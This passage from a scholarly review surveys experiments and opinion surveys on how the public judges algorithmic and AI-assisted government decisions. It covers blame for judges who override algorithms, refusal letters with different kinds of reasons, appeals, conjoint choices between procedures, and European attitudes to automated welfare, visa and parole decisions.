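Legal scholars such as Surden fear that officials will follow an algorithm because overriding it exposes them to more blame. If the public does blame officials more for overriding it, cautious officials will approve nearly all of its recommendations, and review will become minimal without anyone planning it.

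The American experiments by Ozer and colleagues give little support to this fear. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian. Respondents' blame for the judge did not differ significantly between those told the judge had followed the algorithm and those told the judge had overridden it. This was true in the first two samples and in a third sample of 1,423 people surveyed in March 2022. In the first study, the advice also made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge.

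The average obscures a disagreement about overrides. In the 2022 sample, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than those with the least trust did. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame the overriding judge more than a judge who had received no advice. So a judge would have reason to fear overriding an algorithm mainly if the people who affect the judge's career have unusually high trust in experts, as colleagues and superiors may well have.

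The evidence that judges attract blame by seeming to give up their own judgment comes from the same sample. Ozer and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the effect of agreement on blame came from the belief that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. But the effect itself was not significant in this sample and may be close to zero. The researchers also caution that the result was not especially robust.

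In the story, the judge's error is always being too lenient, so a judge who overrides the algorithm always ignores a warning that proves correct. No respondent read about a judge who follows a recommendation to jail somebody harmless. That error is also much harder to notice in practice, because a person in prison cannot show that release would have been safe.

Experiments elsewhere give different answers about blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the government less for an error when AI had made or assisted the decision than when humans had decided alone. Legal scholars had feared that advice from a machine would shield the authority that uses it in this way.

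In the Netherlands, however, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that its 2,483 respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. Respondents did assign more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm in-house than when an outside developer had. Most agencies have to buy their software, so they could escape some of the blame they would receive for the same discriminatory result if they had developed the algorithm themselves.

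The three studies differ in too many ways to attribute their results to national attitudes. The Americans judged an individual who could have decided otherwise, the Chinese respondents judged the government, and the Dutch judged an organisation. Discrimination may also provoke people in a way that an ordinary administrative error does not. Blaming officials less for an error also doesn't mean considering the decision more legitimate. Someone might blame officials less because they seemed to have no real part in the decision, and object to the procedure for the same reason.

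### The missing override rate

Participants in these experiments did not learn how often the human changes the AI's recommendation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described how often the official does a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues described how thorough the review is, and Demir and colleagues identified the decision-maker. In the blame experiment by Ozer and colleagues, respondents learned whether the judge followed the advice in one case, but not how often the judge does so in general.

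Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, told 1,919 American job seekers that a hiring system wrongly rejects 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also told participants whether a human makes the final decision and whether a rejected applicant can ask a human to reconsider, but not how often either human disagrees with the software.

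The phrase "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone" implies that humans rarely override the algorithm, but overrides can also be rare under close review if the human's analysis and the algorithm's nearly always agree. The 2023 participants who rated close review highly might have been less impressed if they had learned that it changed one decision in 100, or they might have taken that as proof that the software is good.

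Participants would also need to know the software's error rate. A board that makes one correct change in 100 cases has fixed every error if the software made only one, but has missed nine if the software made ten.

Three descriptions would be enough for a first direct test. In the first, the board reads every file and changes ten recommendations in 100. In the second, it reads every file and changes one in 100. In the third, it reads one file in ten and changes one recommendation in 100. All three would state the same error rate for the final decisions. If people approved of the second board less than the first, it would mean that they want a human who departs from the advice. If they approved of the first two equally but the third less, it would mean that they are content with a human who agrees with the software, provided the human has read the file.

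A high override rate would not necessarily be good, even if people like it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and that more people are detained as a result.

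## Experiments comparing human review with reasons, appeals and favourable outcomes

An agency can add human review to an automated decision, but it can also explain the decision, hold a hearing first or allow an appeal afterwards. If one of these other measures makes the decision seem as fair as human review does, the reassurance people get from human review may not depend on the human. People who get what they asked for may not care much about any of these measures.

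### Five kinds of refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters in which an authority turns down a request. An asylum seeker can't move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lives; a mother doesn't get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter; and a university rejects a student's application for a master's degree in psychology. The sample matched the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. The paper first circulated in May 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published a later version in 2026.

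About half of the participants read letters signed by an official named Meyer. The rest read unsigned letters that described the decision as completely automatic. Each participant also got one of five kinds of reason, the same kind in all three letters. The table gives the version of each reason used in the asylum case and the average fairness rating across the three cases, on a scale from 1 to 7.

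| Kind of reason | What the letter added to the refusal | Human | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty | The refusal follows the current regulations | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | Only family reunification and similarly important reasons count, and "family" means a spouse or minor children | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that he could have moved if his wife or minor child lived in Hamburg | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
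| Causal | The rule, and that no such relative of his lives in Hamburg | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the automated averages for the last two rows. The table follows the main results, and the gaps can differ by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Giving a reason mattered more than who made the decision. A causal reason added about 1.2 points to the automated letter's score and 0.8 to the signed letter's. An automated refusal with a causal reason scored 0.65 points higher than a signed refusal without one, a difference larger than the human–AI fairness gap. When both letters gave the same reason, the signed one always scored higher.

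Individualised reasons, which apply the rule to the person's own case, narrowed the gap by 60 to 70%. That share is rather uncertain, because the estimated narrowing for a causal reason is 0.39 points with a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.64.

The size of the gap also differed across the three cases. For the university place, it was only 0.06 to 0.08 points with an individualised reason. For daycare, it was 0.26 points with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one, both significant. Henning and Langenbach count the asylum case among those where the gap effectively closed, because the remaining gaps of 0.18 and 0.22 points were not significant. But the margin of error for these estimates is about a quarter of a point, so a gap of 0.4 is still possible.

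Henning and Langenbach did not test why individualised reasons help automated decisions more than human ones. People may assume that Meyer read the file because Meyer signed the letter, but need some evidence, such as a sentence about the sister in Hamburg, that a machine considered the person's circumstances. This would fit the complaint that software reduces people to numbers.

The empty reason gave applicants no information, since an authority always has to follow the regulations, yet it raised the signed letter's score by 0.41 points and the automated letter's by 0.28. Of all the results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that people reward good procedures. In the university case, a signed letter with the empty reason scored about as well as one with an individualised reason, and better than one that stated the actual rule. The rule was long and referred to a section of the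 admission regulations, which may have put people off.

These decisions were easy to explain because each refusal followed from one or two stated criteria. A machine-learning model may combine so many inputs that nobody can say which of them caused the result. Counterfactual reasons are often easier to produce for such a model, but several may be true, and some are useless to the applicant. For example, the asylum seeker can't act on being told that having a wife in Hamburg, rather than a sister, would have helped more.

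German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from its usual requirement to give reasons. If Henning and Langenbach are right, these are the very decisions for which giving reasons would most improve perceived fairness.

### A hearing before an AI judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen and colleagues asked whether courts could make up for not having a human judge. In two vignette experiments, participants in the United States read about consumer arbitration, bail or sentencing. The vignettes differed in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the judge's decision.

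A hearing raised ratings of procedural fairness for both human and AI judges, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. An AI court that offers a hearing or a more understandable decision can seem as fair as a human court that offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this remedy "algorithmic offsetting".

The comparison is unequal because only the machine holds a hearing, but it may be realistic. Where a human judge is too busy to hear the parties and decides from written submissions, a hearing before a machine is a real alternative. Hearings also improved the ratings of human judges, though, so a human who holds one would presumably still have an advantage.

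In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness mattered more in explaining the human advantage than beliefs about whether people have their say, which is what a hearing provides. This also suggests that the hearing compensates for the machine's perceived weakness without removing it.

An old objection to this remedy comes from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. He argued that adjudication is distinctive because the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and that anything that makes their participation meaningless destroys adjudication itself. On this view, a hearing before software that can't respond to an argument is only for show, however fair it seems. The study's participants couldn't check whether the software could respond, because they only read about a hearing. The article appeared in autumn 2022, when few people had ever used software that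 could answer an argument.

### Oversight, explanations and appeals for a refused loan

The most direct comparison between a human overseer and these alternatives comes from Delft University of Technology. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 279 people through Prolific, all with good English, and kept the 267 who passed the attention checks. They read about Kim, who applies online for a loan and gets a refusal within hours. The researchers varied four things independently:

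- **Explanation:** either none, or the weight of each piece of information and what would have changed the result
- **Human oversight:** either none, or a bank employee who checks the decision if the system's confidence is low
- **Appeal:** none, a chance to object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or a completely new decision by a different human
- **Stakes:** a loan for a house or for a holiday

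Explanations raised informational fairness (how well people thought the bank had informed Kim) by roughly one standard deviation. The chance to appeal raised procedural fairness by roughly 0.85. Human oversight made no detectable difference to procedural fairness (p = 0.95), whatever the stakes.

That last result is imprecise, because comparing about 133 people with another 133 gives a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation either way. Yurrita and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, using a strict significance threshold of 0.0045 because they were testing 11 hypotheses. The sample they recruited gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between two equal groups, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

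Other experiments suggest the true effect is much smaller than that. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, minimal review scored about 0.13 standard deviations above full automation. If oversight helped Kim's bank by the same amount, the Delft experiment had about a 4% chance of detecting it. A simpler experiment with the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would need about 930 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

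Yurrita and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 7.4 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data are about seven times as probable if oversight has no effect as they are under the rival hypothesis. This figure depends on which effect sizes the rival hypothesis predicts. If it gives a lot of weight to medium-sized effects, the Bayes factor can favour no effect even when a small effect exists. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of oversight does not have a large effect and that appeals matter more, but it is poor evidence that oversight has no effect at all.

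The oversight was also minimal, because the employee looks only at cases in which the system is unsure, and participants weren't told whether Kim's was one of them. In an earlier study that Yurrita and colleagues cite, Ruotong Wang and others had a human supervise every decision and also found no evidence that this seemed fairer than full automation. These results don't show that people are indifferent to human involvement, since 75 of the 267 Delft participants asked for more of it in written comments, whether or not they had read about the employee. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people class a decision-maker as either human or not human, and that they put a system with occasional human checks in the second group.

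The large effect of appeals should be given less weight too. Procedural fairness was the average of seven questions, one of which was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and telling people that there is an appeal more or less answers that question. The improvement went beyond that question, but not very far. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, so people still disagreed on average. In another experiment, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, Vaccaro and others found that none of their appeal designs made a decision seem fairer.

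Participants saw little difference between an appeal in which the same system reconsidered its decision with new information from Kim and one in which a new human made a fresh decision. The human appeal did better only on whether the process was ethical, in an analysis not planned in advance. With about 89 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but an appeal evidently can help without promising a human decision.

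### Getting what one asked for

Almost everyone in these studies read about a refusal, but Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) varied the outcome in *AI Resource Allocation*. Their 929 participants, close to representative of the German population, tried out an AI system that distributes scarce things: tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences, waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same, then received a decision. The system gave them what they had asked for in two of the four cases.

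People who got the outcome they wanted rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer on a five-point scale, although the procedure was the same. They also gave higher ratings for the fairness of the outcome (by 1.44 points), acceptance (0.69) and trust in the system (0.65). A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of all four ratings. People who scored one standard deviation higher on seeing the task as mechanical rated the procedure only 0.09 points fairer.

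The 0.83-point difference is about 21% of its scale, while the gap between signed and automated letters without reasons was about 9% of its scale. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is crude, but a favourable outcome probably raises approval more than a human signature does. Esch and colleagues had no human decision-maker in their experiment, so they can't say whether a favourable outcome matters as much when a person decides.

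This could mislead agencies that survey their users. Suppose two benefits systems have equally good procedures, but one approves 80% of claims and the other 40%. If the estimate carries over, users will rate the first about 0.33 points higher on procedural fairness simply because more of them had their claims approved. Esch and colleagues point out that the effect could also reinforce itself, because a group that a biased system often turns down may come to trust such systems less, use them less and miss out on what they offer.

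It is partly rational to like a system that grants one's wish. Someone who asks for teamwork and gets it has a little evidence that the system takes preferences into account, but one good result is weak evidence of how the system treats everyone else.

The study also found strong evidence that explaining how the system worked had no overall effect on perceived fairness, trust or acceptance, even among people who lost. Participants got no explanation, a short list of the factors, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. This result seems to contradict Henning and Langenbach.

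The most likely reason is that these explanations all described how the system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision, and participants read them before learning the result. An applicant who loses a garden plot wants to know why, and a diagram of a neural network doesn't explain that. But the general rule in the German refusal letters raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Perhaps readers learned more from that rule than participants in the allocation experiment learned from their explanations. Those participants had just typed in their preferences and experience, so even without an explanation they could guess what the system would consider.

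Everyone knew that the cases were hypothetical. If people respond this strongly to an imaginary allotment, a real kindergarten place could matter considerably more.

### Accepting a lost vote

If losing does so much damage, a procedure that reassures the losers would be very useful. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them as legitimate. Fulay and co-authors tested this with 181 Americans recruited through Prolific, who all lost votes on a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers.

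The researchers varied whether an AI system had interviewed participants about these issues a week earlier. They also varied whether participants then used the display of other people's experiences and predicted views, which included voice recordings, or saw only the result.

| Measure | Effect of the display on people without an interview, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
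| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Feeling that one's input mattered | 0.29 (p = 0.06) |

Willingness to comply, which losers' consent is supposed to produce, rose about half as much as trust. Among people who had done the interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took the loss harder. The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation among those without the display, but it did not significantly increase their trust.

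The researchers in this experiment did not count the votes. They always announced the opposite of what the participant wanted, and selected the profiles in the display so that average support matched that result. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. The majority was invented, although the recordings were real. This was a reasonable way to study losing, and it also shows that a display can make people trust a decision that nobody made. In follow-up interviews, a few participants wondered whether the percentages were real.

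### What can stand in for a reviewer

Only Yurrita and colleagues combined reasons and appeals with human oversight, so there is little direct evidence on whether either improves ratings when a human already reviews the decision. Appeals helped about equally with and without oversight by a bank employee, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate difference. The indirect evidence is better, because reasons improved ratings of signed letters and hearings improved ratings of human judges. Both would probably also improve ratings of an official who takes advice from an AI system.

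Individualised reasons are the strongest candidate to replace a human reviewer if the aim is to maintain perceived legitimacy. An agency that now sends signed refusals without explanation could automate them, explain each one, and expect people to find the new letters fairer, though slightly less fair than if a human gave the same explanation. An appeal can also partly make up for the lack of a human reviewer, even if the system itself reconsiders the case. The law may still require a human, though. Where the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, an explanation doesn't satisfy it.

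Several of these features can raise public approval without improving the decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) warned of human-washing because even a brief human review reassures people. A sentence about "applicable regulations" could do the same without taking any staff time. Approving more applications costs more, but it can also raise public approval without improving how decisions are made, as can showing rejected applicants a carefully chosen group of people.

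Individualised reasons and appeals can give people a way to find mistakes, although they can also mislead if the reasons are false or the appeals always fail. The psychology student's letter lists her eight credits in physiological and biological psychology and the ten she needed. If she has ten, she can check her transcript, see the error and appeal. She could not find the error from a reviewer's signature alone. However, all the reasons in Henning and Langenbach's letters were correct, so nobody yet knows how often people would notice a wrong one.

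## Experiments in which people choose between procedures

When people choose between procedures, they have to make trade-offs, because the one with more human involvement may also be slower, more expensive or less accurate. People who only rate a refusal letter in a survey can give high marks to a human signature, a good reason and a right of appeal without giving anything up. Agencies with fixed budgets face trade-offs similar to those in the choice experiments, since the hours officials spend checking software leave less for other things, such as faster decisions, lower costs or better software.

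A choice between two procedures shows only which one a person prefers, because someone who considers both illegitimate still has to pick one.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between procedures whose features all vary at random. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveying 2,143 UK residents from 19 to 23 December 2019. The sample was demographically similar to the 2011 census. Each respondent saw five pairs of systems that the Home Office might use to decide on work visas and five pairs that a local council might use for residents' parking permits. They chose one system from each pair and rated both for fairness.

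Every system used AI, so nobody could choose a human-only decision. In the descriptions, an administrator processed the application with 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% "of the decision made by the computer algorithm", so the human's share ranged from 0% to 75%. The other features included the algorithm's accuracy, the cost of each application, whether applicants could appeal, and whether the public could find out how the algorithm works.

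The main estimate in a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability that people choose a procedure when one feature changes and the others vary at random.

For visas, giving the human 25%, 50% or 75% of the decision raised the probability that respondents chose a system by 1, 3 and 4 percentage points, compared with giving the human no share. Respondents chose one system from each pair, so the average system was chosen 50% of the time. If the four versions came up equally often, respondents chose systems with no human share about 48% of the time and systems with a 75% share about 52% of the time. Apart from chance differences, both groups of systems had the same mix of costs and accuracy levels, so the human's share explains the 4-point difference.

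The same calculation gives a much bigger difference for accuracy. People chose visa systems with an 80% accurate algorithm about 41% of the time and those with a 99% accurate one about 59% of the time.

If these effects simply add up, people would choose a system that gives the human 75% of the decision and uses an algorithm that is right 80% of the time over a randomly drawn alternative in about 43% of comparisons. They would choose a system with no human share and an algorithm that is right 99% of the time in about 57%. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 percentage points to a system's chance of being chosen, so a 75% human share was worth about as much as 5 percentage points of accuracy or, by the same reasoning, roughly £45 per application.

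This result doesn't show that accuracy is always more important, because the size of an effect depends on the range the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy removes 19 of every 20 errors. If the choice had been between 97% and 99%, human involvement might well have mattered more.

### What people gave up for a human official

Each respondent saw one of two versions of the parking task. In the first, the council issued permits according to where people live and had little discretion. In the second, it had a lot of discretion because it judged people's needs and caring responsibilities. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

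| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share from 0% to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share from 0% to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Human involvement made systems somewhat more popular, but less than accuracy, low cost or a right of appeal did. In all three tasks, a right of appeal increased popularity at least twice as much as a 75% human share did, which supports the Delft loan experiment's finding that appeals matter more than oversight. Human involvement had even smaller effects on fairness ratings. A 75% human share raised them slightly for visas and had no detectable effect for parking.

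Horvath and colleagues expected people to want more human involvement throughout, but in the parking task with a lot of discretion, respondents seemed to want no more than 25% human involvement. This is surprising because judging somebody's caring responsibilities takes more understanding than checking an address. Perhaps respondents worried that officials would favour some applicants. The largest effect of human involvement in each parking task was significant only at the lenient 10% level, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

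The averages also combine groups that responded differently to the human's share. Respondents who prefer dealing with officials in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% human share 54% of the time. The human's share made little difference to the choices of respondents who would rather use an app.

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement makes up for an inaccurate algorithm. Respondents cared about accuracy about as much even when an official made three-quarters of the decision, although an inaccurate algorithm should then do less damage. Of 66 such combinations of human involvement with another feature, only one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Respondents may have overlooked the connection, or they may have taken the accuracy figure to describe the whole process. In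 the example they print, Horvath and colleagues write only that a given percentage "of decisions are correct".

The wording also limits what the experiment can show about minimal review, because even the system with no human share had an administrator who "processes the application". If an official's presence provides most of the reassurance, every system already had it, which would explain why giving the official more to do added little. The same result could also occur if people didn't care much about human involvement. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a system without an administrator.

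### A clinician or better software

A medical experiment included visits with no professional present. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 American adults between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographed the rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each, which produced 36,000 observations.

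| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | +11.1 |
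| Trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |

Bracic and colleagues write that respondents were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but the figure is in percentage points. About half of the visits had a clinician, so people must have chosen those visits roughly 59% of the time and the others 41%. A visit with a clinician was therefore about 45% more likely to be chosen than one without. In the trade press, Brady (2026) reported in *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* that adults were 32.5% more likely to trust AI that performed as well as a medical professional or better. That figure is for choosing a visit rather than trusting AI, and it applies only to AI that outperforms a specialist.

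Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, because specialist-level AI added 24.8 points and a clinician's presence added 18.4. However, the 24.8 points are measured against AI that is worse than a general practitioner, and few patients would want such AI to assess their rash. Compared with AI that is as good as a general practitioner, specialist-level AI adds only 5.7 points and better-than-specialist AI adds 13.4, both less than a clinician adds.

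Assuming again that the effects are additive, people would choose a visit with a clinician and an AI at the level of a general practitioner over a random alternative about 59% of the time. They would choose a visit with no clinician and an AI better than any specialist about 54% of the time. So American patients would give up a good deal of accuracy to have a clinician at the visit, whereas British respondents gave up little to have an official do more of the work on a visa application.

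The clinician may have mattered more because the alternative was having nobody there, or because patients care more about their own diagnosis than about a stranger's visa application. Having a clinician there also cost patients nothing extra. And a clinician can answer questions, look at the rash and calm a worried patient. The description said only that a clinician was "present during the visit" and gave this person no say over the diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues treat presence as a stand-in for oversight, but the choice doesn't show whether a patient wanted company or wanted someone to check the AI.

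### Cost, speed and error

Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked 3,971 MTurk workers in the United States to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker. A human advised by an algorithm was not an option. Each worker imagined applying for a $20,000 car loan, contesting a traffic fine, applying to join a clinical trial, or competing for a coffee shop's gift card. The survey randomly assigned each worker a human or an algorithm, described both, and then let them switch.

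Overall, 52% ended up with the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch take this as evidence against the view that people generally want humans to decide, but the design favored the algorithm, which was sometimes cheaper or faster than the human and never more expensive or slower. When price and speed were equal, only 38% chose the algorithm, and 35% did when they also knew nothing about either side's accuracy.

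The more useful finding is how easily the preference for a human gave way. Each row of the table averages over the other features.

| Situation | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm fairly inaccurate, human fairly accurate | 26% |
| Both fairly accurate | 55% |
| Algorithm fairly accurate, human fairly inaccurate | 79% |
| Same price or benefit | 43% |
| Algorithm offers a better price or benefit | 62% |
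| Same speed | 48% |
| Algorithm faster (two hours against five days) | 57% |
| Survey first assigned a human | 42% |
| Survey first assigned the algorithm | 62% |

Even when the algorithm was inaccurate and the human accurate, a lower price doubled the share of people who chose the algorithm, from 17% at equal prices to 34%. This choice could be reasonable. In the traffic case, a driver who lost would pay $200 if the algorithm decided and $300 if a judge did, so the algorithm would cost less on average as long as it was less than 1.5 times as likely to rule against the driver. Respondents couldn't work this out, because the survey described accuracy only in words.

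The last two rows of the table are evidence against treating these choices as settled preferences. The survey's random assignment changed the share choosing the algorithm by about 21 points, slightly more than the better price did. An agency that makes automated processing the default and lets people ask for a human could report that most people are content with automation, and an agency that does the reverse could report the opposite.

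Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise, but the results from their four situations only partly support this. The algorithm was most popular for the car loan (58%), where far more money was at stake than for the gift card (56%). It was least popular for the traffic fine (44%), the only case in which the state punishes somebody. Respondents may have been reacting to the court's power over them more than to the size of the fine. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, too, an overseer added most to the perceived legitimacy of decisions about parole and policing.

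In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Bambauer and Risch argue that society has little reason to overrule people who accept less accuracy for a lower price, because the trade-off affects only the person choosing. This argument is reasonable for a car loan but weaker for visas, because the British respondents were choosing how the government should treat other people and would not themselves suffer from the errors.

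All of these choices were hypothetical except one, which arose by accident. The survey's software automatically denied the 50-cent payment to workers who failed its attention check, and more than twenty of them wrote to the researchers to ask a human to overrule it. Their appeals don't necessarily show a preference for human decisions, because people who have already lost will appeal to whoever might help.

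### Choosing who divides real money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) paid people according to the decisions they received. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, came from a University of Hamburg subject pool. Most of them earned tokens in three tasks, which stood for luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired the participants, and each one chose who should divide the pair's tokens fairly. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. Participants did this six times with different partners, and one of the six divisions determined their pay. They earned €8.72 on average for 45 minutes.

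The human decision-maker was an anonymous participant who received a fixed fee of €10. The algorithm was based on a survey of 506 people in the UK and Germany who had said how they would divide such earnings. If 76% of them would have left a particular split unchanged, the algorithm left it unchanged with a probability of 76%.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer the human unless they had reason to fear bias. To give some participants such a reason, they had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings and, in one version, let the human decision-maker see which participants shared their taste. This made no difference to how often people chose the algorithm. That fits poorly with the job-application studies by Claudy and colleagues, in which a reminder of human bias reversed people's preference. However, shared taste in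 paintings is a mild reason to expect favouritism.

When participants later saw the decisions, they rated the human's about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for what each decision-maker did with the tokens. This difference just missed the usual significance threshold in the main analysis. Participants were also about a quarter of a point more satisfied with the human's decisions, and that difference was significant. The human–AI fairness gap in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's vignettes was about the same size. Evidently, we can't predict which procedure people will choose from a ratings gap of this size.

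Timing may partly explain why participants chose the algorithm but then preferred the human's decisions. They made all six choices before seeing any results, so they based them on expectations. Mok and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between an analyst and a model until the first mistake. But Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that people punished the algorithm more than the human for inconsistent decisions, which followed no recognisable principle of fairness. They had little chance of detecting such a difference, because only 3% of the human decisions were inconsistent, compared with 13% of the algorithm's.

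Some participants may also have chosen the algorithm because it drew on many people's views. They knew that it used the views of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger whose idea of fairness was unknown. Chugunova and Luhan found that people's attitude to risk did not predict their choice, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but they did not test an algorithm that worked without such input. They also left out decisions made with algorithmic advice, to get a clearer contrast.

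### Paying to overrule the AI

Damiano Paoli, an economist at the University of Bologna, studied people who review decisions rather than people affected by them. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026), a registry entry for a second experiment, summarises the first. Impartial reviewers saw how a human or an AI system had divided money between other people and could overrule the division. They were no more likely to overrule the AI than the human. Their beliefs about how the AI reached its decisions made no difference either.

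The reviewers intervened in 32.6% of cases, but they didn't give the AI the special scrutiny that the law calls for in its warning to human overseers about automation bias. The entry doesn't give the first study's sample size or margin of error, so there may have been a modest difference despite the finding of "no more likely".

In the first study, reviewers didn't know whether the money had come from merit or luck. Even if they disagreed with a division, they may have left it alone because they couldn't be sure it was unfair. Paoli designed the second study to remove this doubt and planned to run it in August and September 2026. In it, 300 Americans learn whether a worker won an extra $4 through performance or by chance, and whether a human or an AI then decided to leave the money with that worker or split it. Changing the decision costs the reviewer 30 cents. The study should detect a difference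 of about 5 percentage points between how often reviewers overrule the AI and how often they overrule the human.

The fee is a good idea because disagreeing takes real reviewers extra time and effort. A reviewer who objects to a decision but lets it stand to save 30 cents is acting, on a small scale, like an official who approves the software's advice because overriding it means more paperwork.

### What a few euros can show about government

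In hypothetical experiments, people may say they would accept an algorithm only because their answer has no consequences for them. In the Hamburg experiment, the result affected people's pay, and most choices still went to the algorithm. This is decent evidence, but only about students dividing a few euros.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about a benefits office. Its participants could lose €3, whereas someone who loses housing benefit can lose their home, and people may want very different things from whoever makes that decision. The experiment also removed most of what might make a human official worth having. The human was a stranger with no duty to give reasons, no superior to complain to and no power to reconsider. If people value human officials because somebody then has to answer for the decision, this experiment could not have detected it.

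Another limitation is that the Hamburg participants chose to take part and had a say in who would decide. Perceived legitimacy matters most when people have neither choice, and paying participants more wouldn't remove this limitation. The results probably apply best to minor decisions that people don't feel strongly about, such as whether to grant a parking permit.

Small stakes would make it easier, though, to test whether people value a human with the final say for more than correcting errors. None of these experiments measured how much people would pay for one, and a few euros would be enough to do it. Suppose software decides who receives €10 and wrongly refuses 10 people in every 100. A reviewer who corrects one of those errors is worth 10 cents to the average applicant, and a reviewer who corrects five is worth 50 cents. If applicants know this and still offer 60 cents for the first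 reviewer, they want something from the human besides corrections. With thousands of euros at stake, such a high offer might only reflect fear of a large loss, but few people are that cautious about €10.

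## Opinion surveys on AI as adviser and as decision-maker

A representative survey can show how many people in a country would accept AI in a benefits office because its sample resembles the whole population, which a group of about 200 students dividing a few euros does not. Surveys are the most common method in this field. Nearly 60% of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used them, compared with 12% that used survey experiments. In general, people support AI more when it assists humans than when it replaces their judgement, though the size of the difference depends on the task and the answer options.

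### Supervision and the final say

The clearest comparison comes from *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), for which Spain's IE University asked people in ten European countries, "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?" They could favour fully automating the decision, favour using AI with some human supervision, or oppose it.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
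|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

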